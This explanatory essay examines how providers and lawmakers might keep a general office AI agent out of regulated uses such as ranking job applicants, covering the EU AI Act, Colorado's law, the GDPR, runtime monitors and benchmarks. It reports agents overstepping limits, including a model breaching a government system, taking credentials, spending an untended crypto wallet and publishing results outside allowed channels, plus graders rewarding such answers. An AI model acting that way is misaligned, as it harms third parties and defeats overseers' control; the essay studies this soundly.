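Suppose the office agent's provider has excluded hiring in all its documents, clearly enough to satisfy the European Commission's draft guidelines. Hiring is then outside the intended purpose, but the software hasn't changed. When a CV arrives in the shared mailbox, the agent may still rank the applicant unless the provider has built in a limit that prevents it.

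### Four ways to keep the agent out of hiring

The easiest limit for a provider to add is a standing instruction that the model reads before every task, such as "do not assess, compare or rank job applicants". The model has to interpret this instruction, and a summary of the mail that mentions each applicant's best qualities might or might not break it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with traditional software, where access rules draw a binary line between what a user may and may not do. A model can also forget instructions during a long job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, although further training helped.

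A developer can also train the model to refuse certain work. The office agent would then decline to rank applicants and pass the applications to the manager, even if a customer had deleted the standing instruction. But the agent's provider usually buys its model from another company. That company has little reason to train the model this way, since other customers may use it in recruitment products that meet the high-risk requirements. Refusals also work best when somebody asks for the work directly. The office manager only told the agent to clear a backlog, so the agent had no request for a ranking to refuse.

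The provider can list the tools and data that the agent may use, instead of shaping the model's behaviour. The office agent might get access to the mailbox and calendar but not the hiring database. If the list includes a broad tool, such as code execution or unrestricted browsing, the agent may reach systems that nobody listed. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft European cybersecurity standard for AI flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

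Finally, other software can enforce permissions from outside the model. The agent gets its own account, and the hiring database rejects that account whatever the model has concluded about its task. Nannini and colleagues argue that any cybersecurity standard for agents must deal with privileges in the system's architecture. Permissions can still fail if the agent finds an employee's password in the shared files, because the database would accept the agent's login as the employee's. The manufacturer would also have to block the agent's network connection to the database or keep passwords where the agent can't read them.

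Even perfect permissions would not stop the agent in the original example from ranking the applications. The applications came by email, and the agent has to read the mailbox to do its job. It needs no extra tool to compare them, and it sends the manager the ranked list in the same kind of message as any other summary. Permissions restrict what the agent can access, but the ranking is an excluded use of text it has already read.

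The machining drawing is much easier to control this way, because a mail server can hold every attachment addressed to an outside customer until an employee approves it. For hiring, the manufacturer could give applicants a separate email address with an inbox the agent can't read, but some would still write to the general address. Software that classifies each action as the agent runs might catch it ranking applicants, but only if the software can identify a ranking.

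### What an assessor can check before sale

Permissions are the easiest of these limits to verify. An assessor can log in with the agent's account, try to open the hiring database and expect the same result every time. A tool list is also easy to compare with the technical documentation, as long as the assessor checks what each tool can access. Both checks cover only the provider's default settings, which a customer may change on the day of installation.

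An assessor can quickly confirm that an instruction exists, but not that the model will follow it. The same is true of trained refusals. The only way to find out is to run the agent many times and count the failures, as testers would under the FDA's proposal for checking that medical devices stay within scope.

An agent that passes such a test may still break the rule occasionally. If it ranks nobody in *n* independent trials, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, that limit is 1%, which would mean about one violation a day at a company that gives the agent a hundred such tasks daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble customers' work.

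### Two agents that went too far

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks. Google's case began with a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the task was to retrieve information from a fictional company's software inside a test environment. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular had mistakenly left internet access open.

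During the exercise in May, Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, saying it had contacted the companies and that Irregular had changed its testing processes.

The OpenAI case began with a much more ordinary task. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account. During internal training and evaluation in June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. When the model struggled to find them, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the government agency Services Australia.

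The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its own response.

That response was slow. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement contradicted this. The government set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.

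Gemini apparently misjudged where the boundary was, so a more carefully designed exercise might have prevented its mistake. The OpenAI model had a clear subject and was still looking for spending figures when it entered the government's system. A more precise statement of purpose would have helped little, because the model was pursuing exactly the purpose it had been given, but by means it was not allowed to use.

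### What incidents in testing show about products

Neither incident happened while a customer was using a commercial product. OpenAI's model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, and Irregular had asked Gemini to break into something. A company selling an office agent could reasonably say that its customers face neither situation.

We also can't tell from the incidents how often agents go too far. Information Age reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Dividing 19 by the number of runs would not give a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many incidents the review missed or how many of those runs gave the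 model an opportunity to overreach.

The Medicare case does show that a harmless research task can lead to a breach that nobody requested. It also bears on commercial products, because companies train and test the models that later go into them. OpenAI also disclosed that a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Forlini reports that the automated grader did not consistently flag this and marked some of the resulting answers correct. If a grader rewards answers obtained without permission, training can make overreach more likely. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked live internet access during training and evaluation.

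Tests can also make a model look safer than it will be in use. OpenAI gave some employees limited access to a model designed to work for long periods, and found unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. In one internal evaluation, the model published results outside the company, although its instructions allowed it to post them only in an internal channel. Earlier models had stopped at technical barriers, but this one was more persistent. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

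METR, an independent AI evaluator, has collected 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It took 24 of them from public documents and believes that most of these occurred during real use. Anthropic's own reports supplied 21 of the 24, which probably reflects which company publishes such cases more than whose agents cause the most trouble. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs, so it concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But it can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

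It is also unclear how EU law treats an incident during testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on a model its developer is still testing, because the AI Act is product law built around placing products on the market. An unreleased model may therefore enter a real company's systems before it has a declared purpose in the legal sense.

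### How often do agents respect limits?

Controlled experiments give a better measure of how often agents exceed their authority. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised. The tasks cover ten fields, including office work, finance and healthcare. In their example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete. An agent that deletes some of them has exceeded its authority, even if they were only advertisements.

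Zhang and colleagues tested agents without the kind of protection that permissions provide. The agents could always carry out the forbidden action, but they could also finish every task without it, and a simulated user answered any questions they asked. Across four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks for running agents, the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst.

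More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), perhaps because developers have concentrated on attacks and obvious harm. They overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they didn't. This doesn't prove asking prevents breaches, since agents may be more likely to ask when a boundary is easy to see.

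Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates with a harsher design. Each of their 648 tasks offers a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has the contact details it needs, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for more material. The researchers evaluated 25,207 runs across 13 models. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks crossed a boundary in **43% to 61%** of runs. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 92% of its runs but stayed within bounds in fewer than half of those successes. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate, at 3% of runs, but completed only 27% of the tasks.

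These figures are almost certainly higher than a typical office would see, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how common the problem is. Some boundaries also came from unstated professional norms, which are easier to miss than an explicit ban on ranking applicants. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%. But for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task cleanly, so most of the violations were probably avoidable.

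*ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents goals they can reach only by doing something they aren't permitted to do. Violation rates ranged from 13% to 66% across models. *ScopeBench* describes these rates as an upper bound for cases where an agent has a legitimate alternative.

Despite their differences, the experiments make it hard to justify a legal exclusion based only on instructions and training. Even a 10.5% failure rate would be poor support for a promise that an agent does not assess job applicants, although none of the experiments tested that promise directly. The experiments also support using external permissions. Cao and colleagues found that agents most often overstepped by collecting too much data early in a task, and a file store can prevent much of that by refusing access.

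### Narrow settings or agents that follow norms

In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a University of Pavia policy brief, Faroldi (2026) doubts that product-style rules can work for general agents at all. He argues that such rules assume a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and risks that somebody can estimate. A general agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs. He says that "helping users" is too vague a purpose to support a risk assessment, and that any purpose specific enough to support one would misdescribe the product.

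One of the two paths he proposes for regulators is to confine some agents to narrow settings, such as a closed programming environment or a fixed medical protocol, where an assessor can still measure risk. He suggests, for example, adding up the violations of set constraints, weighted by their probability. The breach rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are a simple version of this, with one list of forbidden actions per task.

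For more general agents, Faroldi would borrow from the way law governs people. Laws set out what people must and must not do, and people are supposed to treat those rules as reasons, but no one assigns a person an intended purpose or lists their foreseeable misuses. Faroldi thinks developers should build general agents that obey a legal rule because it is a rule, without weighing the penalty against the benefit. He sees the two approaches as complementary, with measurements used to monitor confined agents and norms used to help determine which agents may be deployed at all.

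It is hard to check whether the second path has worked. Faroldi himself says that observers can't reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a norm from one that merely complies with it. An assessor who has to approve the agent before sale has little evidence besides its behaviour, and so must again rely on counting failures in a sample.

OpenAI's disclosures also suggest that a model can recognise a relevant norm and still act against it. Forlini reports that the model that took the hospital data repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, and continued anyway. Another model questioned whether it had permission to spend cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it, then argued that the funds were effectively abandoned and made the payment. Faroldi could fairly reply that nobody had built these models in the way he recommends, but that makes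 the second path a research programme for now. He accepts that it is technically demanding.

Faroldi's objection to declared purposes is also too strong. A provider can describe a broad purpose and exclude particular uses, as in "any office task except assessing job applicants". Such a description can be accurate, and it gives an assessor something definite to test. The exclusion resembles the constraints in Faroldi's first path, which he says regulators can state without knowing exactly where an agent will work. It can't make every other use safe, but the AI Act's high-risk class doesn't depend on listing every use.

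### The price of a narrow agent

Faroldi is right that confinement takes away some of what buyers pay for. The manufacturer bought one assistant so that it wouldn't need separate programs for mail, scheduling, invoices and files. UpDoc, the insulin product, can stop at anything outside its treatment plan without losing value to its customers, because they want it to do only one job. An office agent that stopped whenever a message fell outside a fixed list would leave the manager with most of her backlog.

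Cao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran four of their models in a framework that separates planning from carrying out the plan. The agents crossed fewer boundaries but also completed far fewer tasks without a violation. This doesn't show that every restriction reduces completion so much, since the framework changed how the agents worked and not just what they could access. Monitoring can disrupt work too. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards for the long-running model conservative and has since been adjusting them to interrupt users less.

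Some limits cause little inconvenience. A customer whose contract already excludes hiring loses nothing if the agent can't open the hiring database. Requiring approval for attachments to foreign customers takes an employee a few minutes a day, which is a small burden compared with an export violation. Access can also be temporary. Computer security has long followed the principle of **least privilege**, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its current job. The office agent could have access to the invoice folder only while it processes invoices. It would still be a general assistant over a week, but its access at any moment would be narrow.

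The manufacturer would still have to define these permissions, and a small firm without an IT department may approve everything at installation. The provider is better placed to set narrow defaults and make customers widen them deliberately. Those defaults would also give an assessor a real configuration to examine before sale.

None of this solves the problem of the CVs in the mailbox. The provider can use instructions and training to make the agent less likely to rank the CVs, but tests can only estimate how often it still will. The manufacturer could have an employee remove job applications before the agent sees the mail, but that employee would be doing much of the sorting the company bought the agent to do.

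## Can legal duties attach at the moment an agent acts?

If nobody can reliably stop the office agent from ranking job applicants, lawmakers could attach duties to the ranking itself. They would define a kind of decision or a kind of data, and anyone who used software to make that decision or process that data would have duties to the people affected, however the provider described the product. Colorado has passed such a law for important decisions about people, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed uses of personal data since 2018. Parts of both laws still depend on somebody knowing beforehand what the agent will do. A more ambitious proposal, runtime classification, would have software work this out while the agent is running.

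### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed its first AI statute in 2024 but never put it into effect. Like the AI Act, it regulated "high-risk" systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions from 1 January 2027 and relies on three definitions:

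- **Automated decision-making technology** processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
- A **consequential decision** affects a person's access to, selection for or pay in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.
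- The output **materially influences** the decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

Suppose the metal-parts manufacturer opens a plant in Colorado, and the office manager there uses the agent's ranked list of applicants to choose whom to interview. The law would very probably cover this use even if the provider had excluded hiring in every document. If she deletes the list unread and goes through the applications herself, the law does not apply, because nobody used the output. The law also would not cover a summary that contained no ranking, recommendation or other inference that influenced her choice.

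California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but have a narrower trigger. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. If a manager understands the ranking, reviews it alongside the other relevant information and has authority to depart from it, the system would fall outside California's rules but not Colorado's. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado has no exemption based on size.

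Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing on the draft rules for 26 October. The law firm Seyfarth called the meaning of "materially influences" the most important unresolved issue in the August draft, which offered two possible standards. Both presumed that certain outputs influence a decision unless the company shows otherwise.

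*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the October draft, asked the department to narrow this presumption and give businesses at least twelve months to comply. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

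### What the employer has to know beforehand

A Colorado employer must give notice before it uses covered technology to influence a consequential decision. A prominent public notice is enough, so the manufacturer could comply by adding a sentence to its careers page, but only if it suspected beforehand that its office agent might rank applicants. The manager had only asked the agent to clear a mailbox, so she had no reason to post a notice. When she receives the ranked list, she can still give notice before acting on it, unless the agent has already emailed rejections to the weaker applicants.

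California requires notice even earlier, no later than when a business collects the personal information that it *plans* to process with the technology. If an agent decides to rank a CV that an applicant has already sent, that deadline has passed.

Colorado's duties after a decision suit agents much better. If covered technology contributed to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. An employer that learns of the ranking a week late can still meet these duties if it has kept the records.

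Declared purpose still matters for developers. Under the Colorado statute, a developer owes customers documentation only for uses that match how the product was marketed, configured, sold or licensed. It is liable under the state's discrimination laws only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised or otherwise provided for. If the office agent's developer has excluded hiring, the manufacturer, as the employer, must therefore explain the ranking without the developer's help. The manufacturer has to pass on certain details about the system only if the developer supplied them, so the rejected applicant may learn very little.

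A law about decisions also leaves out much of what an agent does. Of the office agent's three doubtful actions, Colorado's law would cover only the ranking. The reply about insulin concerned the employee's health but probably didn't decide whether the employee could get health care, and the machining drawing wasn't about a person.

### Purposes attached to data

The GDPR also relies on purpose, but ties it to personal data instead of to the product. Under Article 5, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The duty falls on the **controller**, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the CVs in the mailbox, the controller is the manufacturer, regardless of how the provider describes the agent.

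Purpose limitation does little to prevent the ranking. The applicants sent their CVs so that the company could consider them for a job, and that includes comparing applicants. The rule would matter more if the agent searched the CVs for sales contacts at the applicants' current employers, or used the message about insulin when planning shifts.

A shared mailbox contains data that people sent for many reasons, and an agent that can read all of it can combine it in a single step. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to label the data by purpose, or separate it, before the agent starts work. That is easier than predicting the agent's tasks, because the company usually knows why people write to it. But deciding whether a new use is compatible with the old one takes judgement. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the context, the sensitivity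 of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to Colorado's law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Nannini and colleagues list this article among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. It clearly matters if the office agent rejects applicants by email on its own, since the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

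The ranked list is harder to judge because the manager makes the final choice. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, the ranking could count as an automated decision if the manager always interviews the top five and never opens the other applications. An observer might have to follow her through several vacancies to find out whether she does this.

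Some duties under the GDPR also apply before the agent acts. A company that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people so when it collects their data. If its processing is likely to create a high risk for them, it must assess the effects before the processing begins. The company can do neither if it learns what the agent does only from the results.

### Classifying an action through four levels

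Runtime classification is meant to supply the missing knowledge. Before the agent acts, software assigns the proposed action to a category and applies that category's controls. The same agent could then summarise delivery notes freely but have to wait for a person before sending a list of applicants.

Nannini and colleagues outline a four-level structure for this: domain, process, decision type and action. The office agent's ranking could fit as follows.

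| Level | Entry for the ranking | What the software could record there |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Employment | AI Act, data protection and discrimination rules |
| Process | Filling the shop-floor vacancy | Applicants as the people affected, a manager as the person responsible |
| Decision type | Ranking applicants against the advertisement | Human review before anyone uses the list |
| Action | Sending this list of nine names | The model's confidence and anything unusual about these applicants |

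Each level inherits the legal labels, risk profile and responsible people from the level above, unless somebody has entered an exception. For example, acknowledging an application belongs to the same process as ranking it, but the manufacturer could mark acknowledgements as needing no review. A new action therefore doesn't need its own legal analysis if the software can match it to a decision type that somebody has already analysed.

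The software then adds what it can measure at that moment, such as the model's confidence, how unusual the situation is for the system, and who will be affected. It can then require different oversight for two actions of the same type. For example, a short list of similar, complete applications might need an ordinary review, while a list that includes a CV in a language the model handles poorly might need a specialist.

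Matching the action to the right entry is the difficult part. The ranked list goes to the manager like any other message, so the software has to detect that it ranks people, though the text may not contain the word "rank" or any numbers. The check can keep the list from reaching the manager, or a rejection from reaching an applicant, but by then the language model has already compared the applicants.

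The AI Act classifies an agent by the intended purpose of the whole system, so at present the label also has no effect on the agent's class. Nannini and colleagues propose the structure as a way to match human oversight to risk, which the Act requires for high-risk systems. Legislators would have to amend the Act before such a label could trigger new duties.

### Why some rules need the whole sequence

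Many of the rules that companies want agents to follow concern combinations of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* expresses such a rule as a mathematical function:

**π(A, P, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]**

- **A** is the agent's registered identity, including details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- **P** is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed, each with its type, input and output.
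- **s∗** is the step that the agent proposes to take next. Its output is still unknown.
- **Σ** is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have opened confidential files.
- **π** is the rule. It turns the other four into a number from 0 to 1, the probability that taking the step would break the rule.

Suppose the manufacturer decides that once the agent has opened a job application, it may not email anyone outside the company during the same task without approval. The agent may open an application without emailing a customer, email a customer without opening an application, or email a customer and then open an application. It breaks the rule only if it opens an application and then emails a customer without approval.

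A checker that sees one step at a time gets the same information about *b* in the permitted and forbidden cases, so it must give the same answer in both. Allowing *b* lets the agent break the rule, while blocking it means the agent can never write to a customer. Better judgement can't solve this, because the difference lies in a step the checker can't see. Ordinary access permissions have the same limitation, since they depend only on the agent's identity and the type of action.

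The software can avoid rereading the whole path each time by keeping a few running values, such as the most sensitive file opened so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. One example rule scores outgoing messages by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has seen by the top of the scale. If the agent has opened a file at level 3 of 5, every later message to an outsider in that task scores 0.6.

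Such rules can also hold back harmless messages. An email confirming a delivery date reveals nothing about an applicant, but the software would hold it because of what the agent read earlier. A filter that examined the text could let the email through, but it might miss a confidential fact that the agent had paraphrased. Companies will probably need both kinds of check.

When several rules apply, the software combines their scores into one:

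**v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)**

If the violations are independent, *v* is the probability of breaking at least one rule. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give *v* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Depending on *v*, the software lets the step pass, pauses it for guidance or approval, or blocks it and ends the task. Thirty rules with scores of just 0.02 each give a *v* of about 0.45, which might stop an action that no single rule would have stopped.

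The shared record is needed when several agents work together. In an example from the paper, a bank keeps its advisers apart from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both act within their permissions, but the exchange may carry information across the barrier. Monitoring each agent separately would not reveal this. It is still unclear how much of the second agent's history the first should inherit when it receives the result.

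The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of the three people who wrote it are affiliated with Kyvvu, which makes software of this kind, and they acknowledge the software's limits. Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities. An agent that can write and run its own code might also send an email without going through the checker.

Recognising a ranking is also difficult because every rule in the model must be deterministic, always giving the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce it. Software that decides whether a paragraph ranks people will probably use a language model, whose output may differ the next time. The paper's solution is to record the language model's output as another step in the path, which a deterministic rule can then use. An auditor can confirm that the rule handled the label "not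 a ranking" correctly, but not that the label was right.

### A risk estimate that changes with experience

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose monitoring the system's overall risk instead of classifying each action. They define risk as expected harm, weighting the severity of each possible outcome by its probability. They divide this risk approximately among three sources: the system's datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms.

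CENTRY can't observe these risks directly, so it infers them from the system's behaviour in a repeating cycle. It predicts what the system will do next and measures how far the behaviour differs from the prediction. It then searches for changes in the three sources that could explain the difference, and updates its own model. Ordinary interactions vary quickly, but CENTRY assumes the underlying risks change slowly, which helps it separate one odd reply from a lasting problem.

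The updating is Bayesian, meaning that new evidence changes an earlier estimate in proportion to how well each explanation predicts it. A much simplified example, which is not taken from the paper, shows the principle. Suppose a monitor puts the probability that an update has made the office agent's model unreliable at 5%. It then sees a strange reply of a kind that an unreliable model produces 40% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. The new estimate is

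**(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.30**

A second, independent reply of the same kind would raise it to about 77%. CENTRY tracks many hidden quantities at once and has to approximate this calculation.

Each source also has a risk budget, a limit on the harm people will accept from it. CENTRY uses its estimates to adjust how the system uses its data, computing resources and models, so that the total stays within the combined budget. Somebody still has to decide how to measure harm and set the limits. Banerjee and Raju support the framework with an illustrative example and mathematical proofs, each of which relies on stated assumptions. This is much weaker evidence than a trial on agents doing real work.

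Even if CENTRY works as intended, it could miss an act that should trigger legal duties. A capable assistant that finds nine applications and a job advertisement would be expected to produce a ranked list, so the list would cause little surprise, even though it is the most legally sensitive thing the agent does that day. The risk also comes mainly from where the agent works, which the three sources leave out, although Banerjee and Raju say that others could add the setting and outside tools. CENTRY would be more useful for detecting the gradual drift that providers of high-risk systems must watch for after release.

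### How often would a warning be right?

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the actions it looks for are rare. Suppose the office agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 20 are high-risk. The classifier catches 95% of the high-risk actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | About 200 | About 219 |
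| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,780 | About 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of roughly 219 flags are correct, or about 9%, because harmless actions are so common. The classifier wrongly flags 2% of the 9,980 harmless actions, which is about 200 false alarms, or ten times the number of high-risk actions. At a recruitment agency where 200 of the 10,000 actions were high-risk, about half of the same classifier's flags would be correct. To do as well in the office, it would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%.

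Whether 9% is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. If an employee looks at each flagged action for two minutes, this takes a little over seven hours a month, compared with more than 330 hours for checking every action. That could be a reasonable amount of work for catching 19 of the 20 sensitive actions. But if every flag required a formal assessment or a legal notice, the company would do this work about 200 times for actions that weren't sensitive. Employees who find that ten out of eleven warnings are wrong may also start approving flagged actions without looking.

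The remaining error matters most to the person affected. If the one action the classifier misses is the ranking of applicants, nobody reviews it and the applicants are not told. A classifier that fails to recognise a ranking written as friendly prose will probably miss it at every vacancy, so an average error rate of 5% could hide a kind of action that it never catches.

All these error rates are invented. Measuring real ones would require many records of agents at work in which experts had marked the violations. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that not enough such records exist yet. The experts would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, and lawyers are still debating that in the case of the ranking.

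### An assessment can't wait for the action

The provider of a high-risk system must test it, document it and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This work takes months, so if software detects that an agent is about to rank applicants, the provider cannot finish it before the agent acts. Gardhouse and colleagues trace this difficulty to the AI Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it is released and that its risks stay relatively stable.

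Some legal duties can attach when an agent acts, because software can carry them out in seconds by pausing the action, asking a person, saving a record or adding a notice to a message. Duties that require evidence have to start earlier, so a workable law would separate the two kinds. The provider would assess certain types of action before release and prepare controls for each. At runtime, a classifier would only select the controls for that type of action, and the agent would have to stop or hand over any action that fitted no assessed type.

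The provider would then have to list in advance the sensitive types of action that its agent may perform. This is less demanding than predicting every task, because one entry for ranking applicants would cover that action however the agent came to do it. But a provider that didn't want to pay for testing the agent in recruitment would leave that entry out, and the agent would use its ability to recognise the task only to refuse it. Applicants would still be better protected than if only the contract excluded that use.

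### Who checks the classifier?

Runtime classification would also let the provider's software determine which legal duties apply. The provider saves money whenever the software labels an action harmless, and the provider can adjust the threshold for flagging actions, probably without anyone outside the company noticing. Providers already classify their own products under the AI Act, but they do so in a document that an authority can read, whereas a runtime classifier would classify thousands of actions a day.

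Part of the answer is to stop treating the label as legally conclusive. The duty would apply whenever an agent actually ranked applicants, and the label would only be evidence of whether the company had tried to comply. A court could then reject the label, as it can reject a company's claim that a dismissed worker was never an employee.

Authorities could also approve the classifier in advance. An independent tester would run it on examples the provider had never seen, and the authority would set a maximum rate of missed actions. The approval would apply to one version. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes storing a cryptographic fingerprint of an agent's definition to detect later changes, and the same technique could show whether a company was still using the approved classifier. Updates could follow a plan the authority had accepted beforehand, as the FDA allows for medical devices.

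Checking the classifier in use is harder. In the example above, one high-risk action is among the about 9,781 that the software did not flag. An inspector who examined 300 of these at random would have only a 3% chance of finding it. The inspector would learn much more by planting test cases. If the inspector sent 300 fictitious batches of applications to a test copy of the agent and the classifier caught 285 of the resulting rankings, its true detection rate for such cases would probably be between 92% and 97%.

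These tests require funding and people qualified to judge them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments currently struggle to provide the deep technical expertise and costly investment needed to supervise agents. Regulators would also have to decide who bears the loss when an approved classifier misses a ranking. If approval protected the company completely, the applicant would lose her rights because of a known error rate, but if it offered no protection, providers would have less reason to seek it. One compromise would reduce the fine for a company that used an approved classifier properly, while preserving the applicant's right to an explanation and a human review.

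### The cost of recording everything

A rule about sequences requires a log of what the agent has done. For the office agent, a complete log would include the CVs, the employee's message about insulin and everything else it read in the mailbox. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges that the log contains the sensitive data it is meant to protect. The classifier would also have to read messages unrelated to any regulated decision, and it might label an employee's private question as medical to find out whether a medical rule applies.

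The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Colorado's law, by contrast, requires employers to keep, for at least three years after a consequential decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance.

The paper suggests keeping two kinds of record. Auditors would have broad access to basic facts, such as the type of action, the rule that applied and whether a person approved it. Message contents would be stored under stricter limits, and only people investigating an incident could open them. This would work well for the machining drawing, since the log could show the file's classification, the customer's country and the approval without containing the drawing.

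Deleting message contents early and keeping only the labels works less well for the ranking of job applicants, because nobody can check a label such as "message to manager, not a ranking" without reading the message. If the manufacturer deletes the contents after a month, an applicant who complains in the third month may be unable to show that the label was wrong. A company could keep the text of messages that mention job applicants for longer, but it would rely on the same classifier that labels the messages to identify them.
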